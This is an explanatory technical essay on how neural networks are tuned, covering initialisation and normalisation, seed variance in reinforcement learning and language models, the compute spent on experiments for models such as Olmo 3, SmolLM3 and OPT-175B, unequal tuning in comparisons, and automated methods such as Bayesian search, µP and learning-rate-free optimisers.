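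Backpropagation sends error terms back through the same weights, so they can grow or fade in the same way. If they fade, the early layers hardly learn. Large net inputs also slow learning, because each update is multiplied by the slope of the activation function, which for a sigmoid is 0.25 at a net input of 0 but only 0.007 at a net input of 5. This probably explains much of why Kolen and Pollack's XOR networks failed more often with large starting weights.

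Setting the variance of a layer's weights to 1 divided by its number of inputs keeps the forward signal steady. Keeping the backward signal steady requires dividing by the number of outputs instead. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a compromise, a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the two numbers. For a layer with 300 inputs and 100 outputs, this gives a variance of 0.005 and typical weights of about 0.07.

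The right value of v also depends on the activation function. A rectified linear unit sets about half of its net inputs to zero, which halves the average square of the signal, so v has to be 2/n. Keeping v at 1/n in a fifty-layer network of rectified linear units would shrink the signal's variance by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

Scaling the starting weights keeps the signal steady only at the start, because training then changes the weights. Normalisation corrects the signal throughout training. In layer normalisation, the network subtracts the average of a layer's values, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a layer multiplies the variance by 1.1 or 0.9, it matters little because the next normalisation undoes the change.

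Another approach is to use residual connections, in which a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This gives both the signal and the error terms a direct path through the network. If each of fifty layers adds 2% to the variance, the variance grows by a factor of 2.7, but if each adds 10%, it grows by a factor of 117. Designers therefore usually combine residual connections with normalisation or make each layer's contribution small at first.

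### The craft rules of 1998

Practitioners already knew many of these points in the 1990s. Le Cun and colleagues collected them as tricks "rarely exposed in serious technical publications" and tried to explain why they worked. People still use most of their advice in some form.

"Efficient BackProp" (1998) recommends shuffling the examples and changing the weights after each one, because averaging over the whole training set before every change wastes computation when many examples are alike. Developers still shuffle, but they now average over small batches of examples, which suit modern processors better. The paper's advice to give every input an average of zero and a similar variance still holds for measurements such as pixel brightness. A language model turns each token into a learned list of numbers, so its developers do most of the rescaling inside the network, with normalisation layers.

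Giving the starting weights a standard deviation of 1/√n is the same as setting v = 1/n above. Le Cun and colleagues also wanted a separate learning rate for each weight, which Adam provides using a different formula. They judged that most classical methods that use both slope and curvature were impractical for large networks, and few developers use those methods in their original form today.

Their favourite activation function, a stretched hyperbolic tangent, has fared worse. It is an S-shaped curve that runs symmetrically from negative to positive values. Most large networks now use rectified linear units or smoother relatives instead. Hyperbolic tangents lasted longer in reinforcement learning. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard program that used them alongside normalised inputs, starting weights scaled layer by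 layer and a falling learning rate.

### Why one cannot tune the settings one at a time

The best value of one setting often depends on the others, which makes tuning harder. In the bowl with two curvatures, for example, if momentum carries nine-tenths of each weight change over into the next, the limit on the learning rate rises from 2/λ to 3.8/λ. The rate of 0.021, which diverged without momentum, now shrinks the distance tenfold in about 50 steps in both directions.

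Learning rate and batch size are connected through noise. The slope calculated from a batch differs from the slope for the whole training set by a random amount, so with a constant learning rate the weight never settles at the bottom of the bowl. If σ² is the variance of that random amount, the weight ends up scattered around the bottom with a variance of

ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

For a small learning rate this is close to ησ²/2λ. Lowering η towards the end of training therefore reduces the scatter, which is the usual reason for a falling schedule. Doubling the batch size halves σ², so it has about the same effect as halving η. An engineer who changes the batch size may therefore have to search for a good learning rate again.

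The strength of regularisation also depends on the learning rate, η. With the 0.2% shrinkage that Rumelhart and colleagues used, a weight stops changing when the shrinkage cancels the gradient descent step, which is proportional to η. Doubling the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.01 therefore halves the pull of the same 0.2% shrinkage towards zero, relative to the gradient.

Even the remedies interact with other settings. If normalisation directly follows a layer, doubling all of that layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged. But it also halves the slopes, and because the weights are now twice as large, each step changes them by only a quarter as much in proportion to their size. This has the same effect as cutting the layer's learning rate to a quarter of its value.

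Trying three values for each of nine settings takes 19 runs when varying one setting at a time from a common starting point. Trying every combination takes 19,683 runs, which is why search methods and rules for predicting good settings matter.

### Seeds and code details in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the network's own actions produce the examples it trains on, so a small difference early in training can change all the later ones. In the late 2010s, several groups measured how much results could differ for this and other reasons.

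In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a network to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They repeated the training ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods, and a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016. This was only one of 126 ways to split the runs, so it doesn't show how often an average of five runs is misleading. But five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that all the papers Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

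The code affected the results even more than the seed did. Henderson and colleagues compared three programs for the same method, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. With the same main settings on HalfCheetah, the three programs averaged rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. They differed in details that papers often left out, such as the optimiser for a second network that predicts future reward.

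Enlarging the network had opposite effects in two methods. With TRPO on Hopper, replacing two hidden layers of 64 units each with layers of 400 and 300 units raised the average reward from 2,674 to 2,980. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a simpler successor to TRPO, the same change lowered it from 2,790 to 61. On average, each PPO update changed the larger network's behaviour about 33 times as much as the smaller one's. Henderson and colleagues suggested that the learning rate or another setting might have to be adjusted to compensate. They said such interactions between settings were part of the reason published results are hard to reproduce.

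The reward also needs care. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change the task, but with one method on HalfCheetah, the network failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. In a swimming task, a simulated body could earn about 130 by curling up and flailing. Three of the four methods compared earned less than that on average, so anyone who looked only at the score could have mistaken the flailing for good swimming.

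Engstrom and colleagues went on to ask why PPO did better than TRPO. Most researchers credited clipping, PPO's rule that an update gains nothing further from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion. But the standard PPO program also contained nine other details that its published description barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaled rewards and a cap on the size of the slopes. Engstrom and colleagues trained both methods with and without details of this kind, using at least 80 networks for each average:

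| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The details improved both methods on every task, and on each task their largest effect exceeded the largest effect of switching methods. The choice of method still mattered on Humanoid, where TRPO, the older method, did better than PPO once it had the details. That comparison somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details but used the standard program's combination for PPO.

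They also trained PPO without clipping, using a tuned set of implementation details, and it beat clipped PPO without those details on all three tasks. Clipping doesn't keep the probabilities within its limits, because at the first step of an update the new network is identical to the old one. Clipping therefore has no effect at that step, and the optimiser alone determines how far the weights move. The best learning rate also depended on the details. On Walker2d, it was 0.0004 for PPO with them and 0.0001 without.

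A much larger experiment, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), covered more than 250,000 training runs on five control tasks. One surprise was how much the results depended on the actions a network tends to take before training, which few people had thought of as a setting.

### What changes between runs of a language model

Pre-training is less erratic, at least when only the seed changes. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and which examples went into each batch, while the code, data and hyperparameters stayed the same. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar for nearly all 50 models.

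The exceptions were two of the ten largest models. Their loss spiked during training, and they finished with unusually low scores. Statistics of their weights began to look abnormal long before the scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably. Stopping a run that late would save little computation.

Models with similar scores also disagreed on many answers. Agreement between models from different seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two models would match on a quarter of the questions by chance, they gave the same answer to about 62% of them. These were small models that often guessed wrongly, and stronger models would agree more often by being right. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025)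 compared the probabilities that models gave to each next token. During training, models from different seeds first grew more alike and then drifted apart, and only the larger ones slowly came together again. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and content words.

Larger models have also shown stable average scores but variable results on individual tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial sequences of brackets before text helps. Across three seeds with 3 billion parameters, the average scores of ordinary models were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the brackets added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. The main experiments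 used single runs because of the cost of computation.

When repeating full runs would take too much computation, researchers sometimes repeat only the end. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) ran the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training three times, each time on different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, though scores on one science test ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. The three models shared their starting weights and most of their training, so these differences probably understate the variation between complete runs.

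Very little randomness seems enough to produce most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a model with 300 million parameters, each with new starting weights and a new order of examples. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the order gave 0.0072. If the variances from the two sources added, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the result agrees with earlier findings that a tiny disturbance can change the course of training, much as it did in Kolen and Pollack's small networks.

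Fine-tuning results can vary much more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on a range of language tests. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). No seed did better than the others across the tests, including 42, which many practitioners believe is lucky.

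## How much tuning does a network take in practice?

One can measure how much tuning a network took by counting trial runs, comparing the computation used for experiments with that used for the final run, counting the changes engineers made during a run, or adding up staff time. For large language models, the experiments often take more computation than the final run, which produces the released model and may need little or no adjustment.

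All of these measures include more than tuning. Developers also run experiments to test new methods, track down bugs or learn how a network behaves, and some runs crash. Many experiments are ablations, in which researchers change or remove one component and train again to see what difference it makes. Ablations count as tuning when researchers use them to choose the data for the final run, but not when they use them only to explain a result. Published totals rarely separate these two uses.

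### The jobs behind one published model

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examines the logs of every training job behind LISA, a network that labels the grammar of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. Over 172 days, its developers ran 123 grid searches, each of which tried every combination from a short list of settings, for a total of 4,789 jobs, or about 39 per search. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which indicated a crash, and the longest lasted nine days. All the jobs together took enough computing time to keep about 60 graphics processors (GPUs) running constantly for the 172 days.

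| | GPU-hours | Cloud computing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 120 | $52–175 | $5 |
| Tuning it for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | $103,000–350,000 | $9,870 |

The project took 2,000 times as much computation as training the model once, but that includes the work of inventing the model. The middle row is closer to the computation needed for tuning alone, because by then the design is finished and only the settings need adjusting for the new data. That figure is an estimate, whereas the number of jobs in the last row comes from the logs.

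### How much computation goes into experiments

For language models, the best figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models with their data and code. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs behind the institute's OLMo models. The developers used these runs to make training more stable, compare starting weights, and choose hyperparameters and data mixtures. Of these runs, 531 were for the two largest sizes of ordinary model, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about a third of the total, and the final runs used 913.

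The share was much higher for the institute's next family, Olmo 3, which has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82% went into hyperparameter searches, failed runs, ablations and tests of data mixtures:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
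| Pre-training | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 82.2% |

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. The final runs were short, but finding the right mixture of texts took 39 times as much computation as those runs. The totals exclude another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on a different kind of processor, used to generate artificial training data.

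Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the rise to the growing number of training stages, each with its own hyperparameters and data to choose. That can only be part of the explanation, because development would still account for 79% of the computation without the three post-training stages in the table. The rise was also steeper than they suggest. They give the earlier share as about 50% of the total, but in the 2025 figures development used half as much energy as the final runs, so its share was a third.

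Some stages also take much more compute to repeat than others. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the final preference fine-tuning took 661 GPU-hours and the final reinforcement learning took 95,900. Most of the difference comes from generating the model's answers during reinforcement learning, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Developers can therefore try many settings in full runs of preference fine-tuning, but few in full runs of reinforcement learning.

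The line between a trial and a final run isn't always clear. At one stage the developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model twice, with learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.00008, and merged the two sets of weights. Both count as final runs, but if the developers had kept only the better one, the other would have counted as development.

A team with a proven recipe needs fewer experiments. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The main pre-training run took 276,480 GPU-hours. More than 100 ablations took another 115,200, and debugging and a restart took 46,080, which together made up 37% of the total. An average ablation therefore took at most about 0.4% as much computation as the main run.

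SmolLM3's developers had a working recipe from their previous model and took the basic architecture from Meta's Llama models. Hugging Face notes that building on earlier models is normal practice. The first Qwen models also started from Llama's architecture, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. A count of one project's trials therefore leaves out the tuning that other teams had already done.

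Settings from earlier models give developers a good first guess. Hugging Face lists the settings of eight language models with between 3 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Their peak learning rates all lie between 0.0002 and 0.00042, and for six of the eight, developers raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps. Batch sizes vary far more, from 2.3 million to 128 million tokens.

First guesses about training data can be wrong. Scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they seem like excellent training material. Hugging Face suggests that the papers' narrow academic style is the reason, and advises developers to test every change, however small.

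### What companies spend

Companies publish much less about their experiments, but their accounts allow rough estimates. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. They accounted for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, each over a one-year period between mid-2024 and late 2025.

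The OpenAI estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1 billion on computing for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed it was spread over two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in all. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the final runs, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs, 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Those ranges put the cost of the run anywhere from about $130 million to about $1.2 billion.

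Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so OpenAI almost certainly spent most of the money on something other than that run. Most of the money may not have gone into tuning, though, because Denain and Wu note that the rest also covers basic research, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Their figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so experiments may make up a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the cost.

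Spending on experiments can also rise while final training runs shrink. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Developing Olmo 3 would have cost between $10 million and $21 million at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. It also emitted about 2,757 tonnes of carbon, roughly four times as much as the final runs.

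Staff time is much harder to find in published reports. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough processors could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, and that post-training and adding languages would take a few more people. SmolLM3 took about three months. These figures suggest that large-scale tuning requires more computation than labour, but they come from a team that had already trained several models and had the software it needed.

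### The OPT-175B logbook

Between November 2021 and January 2022, researchers at Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. They published a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept the run going, and Meta AI presented it as a record of the human effort as well as the computation.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers restarted the model's training by hand at least 35 times. Faulty hardware caused these restarts, so they weren't tuning. Each time, the engineers paused the run, looked for the bad machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last saved copy of the weights. They replaced more than 100 machines over two months, and they estimate that the system also restarted itself at least 70 times.

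The engineers planned for the learning rate to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then fall slowly to a tenth of its peak, but they had to change it several times during the run. When the loss diverged, meaning it climbed instead of falling, they went back to an earlier copy of the weights and continued with a lower learning rate.

The engineers used two measurements to choose where to restart. One was the size of the activations in the last layer, which rose sharply around the time of a divergence. The other was a scale factor that the program needed because it used 16-bit numbers to save memory. Very small slopes round to zero in this format, so the program multiplied the loss by the factor before calculating the slopes and divided the slopes by it afterwards. It reduced the factor automatically whenever a number became too large to store. During divergences the factor fell rapidly towards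 zero, so the engineers picked restart points where it was still at least 1 and where the activations shrank afterwards.

Early in the run, the engineers also lowered the cap on the overall size of the slopes from 1.0 to 0.3, which made training more stable. They replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scale factor rescued the run from some divergences but not others. A newer version of the training software also helped keep the activations down.

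Zhang and colleagues described what accompanied the divergences but didn't identify their cause. They had copied most of GPT-3's hyperparameters to reduce the risk of instability. A high peak learning rate may have contributed, since lowering the rate helped. Across the smaller OPT models, the peak rate fell from 0.0006 to 0.00008 as model size increased, but it rose to 0.00012 for OPT-175B.

The team did some of the tuning before the big run. When it trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters, certain parts of a large text collection seemed to cause sudden jumps in the size of the gradients, so the team left those parts out of the training data.

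### Explained faults and smooth runs

Developers can explain some failures completely, especially when the cause is a bug. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that splits each layer's weights across several processors. The code gave every processor the same random seed, so parts of a layer that should have started with different weights started with identical ones.

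Another bug appeared during fine-tuning. Test scores looked fine, but when the developers chatted with the model and asked it to speak like a pirate, it didn't. Their program had removed from every training example the instructions about which character to play. Fixing the bug left the test scores unchanged, so a search that used only those scores would never have found it.

Other faults came from the choice of data. One set of science-heavy examples led a SmolLM model to answer greetings such as "How are you?" with equations, so the developers wrote a set of everyday conversations to correct this. SmolLM3 could switch between short answers and extended reasoning in its first reply but usually failed to do so later in a conversation. The developers traced this to a lack of examples that switched partway through a conversation, and adding some greatly improved the results. Trials of this kind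 took little compute, with the first fine-tuning experiments each running for 30 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs.

Some much larger runs have needed no rescue. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without an irrecoverable jump in the loss or a return to earlier weights. Moonshot AI reported no jumps at all for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

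These smooth runs still depended on earlier experiments. Before training Kimi K2, its developers had found that a newer optimiser, Muon, could make some scores inside the attention layers grow out of control. They added a rule that shrinks the weights that produce these scores whenever the scores pass a limit. DeepSeek stated that its published training cost for V3 excluded earlier research and experiments.

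One smooth run doesn't show that its settings are safe, either. When van der Wal and colleagues changed only the random seed, the loss spiked in two of their ten largest models, so a single run would probably have shown no problem. Nobody repeats a run the size of Kimi K2 ten times to see how often it fails.

### How unequal tuning creates false progress

Researchers usually test a new method by comparing it with an older one. If they tune the new method more carefully than the older one, it can look better even when it isn't.

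Suppose that an old method and a new one are equally good. With either, random choices of settings give an average accuracy of 70%, and the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A researcher who tries the old method with one random choice of settings can expect 70%. If she tries the new method with 20 random choices and reports the best result, she can expect about 71.9%, a difference that comes entirely from the extra trials.

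Some of that difference may last, because better settings do help, but they would have helped the old method just as much. The rest is luck with the random seed or the test questions and disappears when somebody repeats the experiment.

Claims about speed have the same weakness. In a quadratic bowl with a curvature of 1, gradient descent needs 22 steps to shrink the distance from the minimum tenfold at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 4 at a learning rate of 0.5. A researcher who left the old method at 0.1 and ran a renamed copy of it at 0.5 could report that the new method was more than five times as fast.

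When Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom published *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* in 2018, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from the 1990s that reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. Researchers had reported better results with several newer designs. Melis and his colleagues used a large automatic search to tune the LSTM and some of those newer designs, and the LSTM did better on two standard collections of text. Much of the apparent progress had come from differences in tuning and regularisation.

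A similar problem affects the search for faster optimisers. Developers of several alternatives to Adam had claimed that theirs trained language models much faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared a range of these optimisers after tuning each separately. Some were still faster than a well-tuned Adam, but by less than their developers had claimed, and the advantage shrank as the models grew.

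Comparing optimisers with the same settings is unfair, because a learning rate that suits one can be poor for another. They should also be compared only at the end of training, because the loss often drops quickly once the learning rate falls, and an optimiser that is behind halfway through can finish ahead.

Strubell and colleagues recommended that researchers report how long they spent tuning and how sensitive their models are to the settings. Readers could then see whether the older method had been tuned as much as the new one. The AlgoPerf tests of training methods go further, with rules that set how much tuning is allowed.

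### One run, a research programme and a user

A team can't tune a very large run by repeating it. Even for SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, the main run used as much compute as 240 average ablations. Its developers therefore settled most choices beforehand, on smaller models or shorter runs, though Hugging Face warns that results from small experiments sometimes don't hold at full size. During the main run, engineers can still lower the learning rate or return to an earlier copy of the weights, as OPT-175B's engineers did.

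A research programme needs far more tuning than its final runs suggest. For each GPU-hour of final training, Olmo 3 took 4.6 GPU-hours of development and the pre-training of SmolLM3 took about 0.6. These ratios depend on how much a team already knows, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns which ideas work could skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

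Using a trained model as it is requires no tuning, because its weights are already fixed. Hugging Face advises anyone considering training a new model to first spend a few days building on an existing one. If giving that model instructions and tools isn't enough, fine-tuning it usually costs far less than training a new one. Fine-tuning requires some tuning by hand, but a trial on a small model may take only a few GPU-hours.

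## Can the tuning be calculated or automated?

Part of the tuning can be calculated or automated. Programs can choose which settings to try, and formulas can adapt some settings from a small network for use in a large one. Some optimisers set their own learning rate, and AI agents can run long series of experiments. These methods leave people with far fewer choices to make, but someone still has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result and which options to consider.

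### Searching for settings

Grid search, which tries every combination, needs 5⁷ = 78,125 runs for seven settings with five values each. Le and colleagues write that the vast majority of practitioners rely on grid search, so most grids must be small. The average search for LISA had barely enough runs to cover two settings with six values each, which is 36 combinations.

Random search draws a random value for every setting from a chosen range. With 60 independent trials, the chance that at least one lands in the best 5% of combinations is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, however many settings there are. Random search also wastes less computation when some settings hardly matter, because 60 random trials test 60 different learning rates, whereas the grid of 78,125 runs tests only five.

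However, a combination in the best 5% can still be poor. Suppose training works well only if each of the seven settings falls in a particular fifth of its range. Good combinations then make up 1/78,125 of the space, and 60 random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one. If only two of the settings matter, good combinations make up 1/25 of the space and the chance is 91%. Random search therefore works best when few settings matter or somebody has already narrowed the ranges.

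Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function turns the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the program tries the combination with the highest score. A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero.

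Suppose that the lowest loss so far is 3.00. One combination, close to several earlier trials, has a predicted loss of 2.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Another, in an untried part of the space, has a predicted loss of 3.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.020 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The program tries the second, even though its predicted loss is worse, because it has a better chance of a large gain.

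These calculations take little time compared with training. In an example from *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025), choosing the next settings took about 10 seconds, and testing them on a language model took about 2.3 hours. Many researchers still tune by hand, which lets them use what they already know.

Basu and colleagues' method, PriMO, adds this knowledge to the search. A researcher describes where the best settings probably are, and PriMO multiplies the acquisition score by that guess, raised to the power exp(−n²/d). Here n is the number of Bayesian trials so far and d is the number of settings. With four settings, the power falls from 0.78 after one trial to 0.02 after four, by which point the guess has almost no effect. PriMO also ignores the guess in a quarter of its choices, so a wrong guess does limited harm.

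Bayesian optimisation has settings of its own, including the acquisition function and the form of the statistical model. Le and colleagues add that it generally assumes performance changes smoothly with the settings, which isn't always true. Other programs, such as Hyperband, save computation by stopping poor trials early. They can discard good settings, because a run that is behind halfway through can still finish ahead.

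Somebody also has to choose the space that all these programs search. If the best learning rate is 0.0003 and the search covers 0.001 to 0.1, extra trials won't find it. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) write that search replaces the problem of finding good settings with the problem of finding a good search space, and that the space still comes from "the mysterious well of expert intuition".

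### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

Even 60 trials are far too many for a very large network. Developers therefore tune a small network and use its settings for the large one, but the best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider. Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, is a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates so that a rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one.

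With Adam, µP makes the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers inversely proportional to the width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose a rate of 0.004 works best at width 256. A network of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide, so its rate should be 0.004/16 = 0.00025.

A wider layer needs a smaller learning rate because each unit's net input sums the changes from more weights. Adam divides each weight's slope by that slope's typical size, so early in training every weight changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. The direction of each change depends on the activation that the weight multiplies, so the changes mostly push the unit's net input the same way. If the activations are about 1 in size, a rate of 0.004 changes the net input by about 0.004 × 256 ≈ 1 at width 256, but by about 16 at width 4,096. Dividing the rate by 16 brings the change back to about 1.

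The random starting weights need to be divided only by the square root of the width, because their contributions to the net input partly cancel.

How the learning rate should change with width depends on the type of parameter and the optimiser. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), parameters that form a matrix get a lower learning rate as width grows, while those that form a single list keep the same one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) divides the learning rate by width for Adam but not for plain gradient descent.

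Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 that µP could work for large language models. They tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published results for that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as pre-training it. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) mentions a later study that tested the method on models with up to 10 billion parameters.

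Researchers have since extended µP to other kinds of network. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) derives rules for networks used in physical simulations. Deeper networks need a separate correction. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result that the learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to the number of layers to the power 3/2, so a network with four times as many layers needs an eighth of the rate. It also derives a rule of this kind for image networks and transformers.

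The existing proof that the best learning rate stabilizes as width grows applies only to networks whose layers are all linear. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments, and carrying a learning rate over from a small network to a large one has not always worked. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which trains networks to replace slow calculations in particle physics, reports "a clear instability" when a learning rate tuned on a small network was used on large ones.

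Much of the recent debate concerns weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay does more than µP to keep update sizes consistent across network widths. The paper concludes that µP mostly acts like a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and that developers could largely replace it by changing that initial rise.

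This finding also explains a problem with the usual version of AdamW, a common form of Adam with weight decay. Each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, so dividing the learning rate by 16 also divides the shrinkage by 16. Kosson and colleagues report that µP carries over well only when the shrinkage doesn't depend on the learning rate. A developer using the usual version would have to multiply the weight-decay setting by 16 to compensate.

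*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes recent findings that µP helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that some ways of scaling a network carry the learning rate over reliably without any weight decay. In these experiments, weight decay made the loss of large models easier to predict but somewhat worse when the number of training steps was fixed. How weight decay should change with size remains unresolved.

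µP replaces a search on a large network with one on a small network, which takes less computation. It doesn't determine which data to use, and Kasimbeg and colleagues note that work on scaling rules generally keeps the data and basic design the same at every size.

### Optimisers that set their own learning rate

A learning-rate-free optimiser works out the overall size of its steps during training. Many of these methods start from a formula for a bowl-shaped loss. If training will last K steps, the best constant learning rate is

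η = D / (G√K)

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones and G is an upper limit on the slope. With D = 10, G = 2 and K = 10,000, the rate is 10/(2 × 100) = 0.05.

Nobody knows D before training, so the optimiser has to estimate it. DoG, or Distance over Gradients, uses the furthest the weights have moved from their starting point so far as its estimate. Prodigy starts with an estimate of one millionth and raises it as training provides more information. Mechanic instead takes the movements computed by an ordinary optimiser, such as Adam, and rescales their total. The theory behind these methods assumes a much simpler loss than a neural network has, so only experiments can show how well they work.

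Kasimbeg and colleagues tested seven such methods on eight workloads from AlgoPerf. The workloads covered predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images, recognising speech, predicting the properties of molecules and translating text. Each had a target score and a maximum number of steps. Each method had to use the same settings on all eight workloads, to test whether it could work without being tuned for each new one.

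Only one of the methods reached any target with its published default settings, and it did so on a single workload. Prodigy scored 0.57 out of 100 on translation, where the target was 30.85. The test was severe because it used no weight decay and no learning-rate schedule, and the developers of four of the methods recommend a schedule. But it showed that replacing Adam with one of these optimisers and leaving everything else at its default doesn't remove the need for tuning.

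Kasimbeg and colleagues then looked for better defaults. They tried 200 random configurations of the remaining settings, such as weight decay and momentum, on each of the eight workloads, which took 1,600 training runs per method. Only Prodigy and Mechanic did well enough in the first search to continue.

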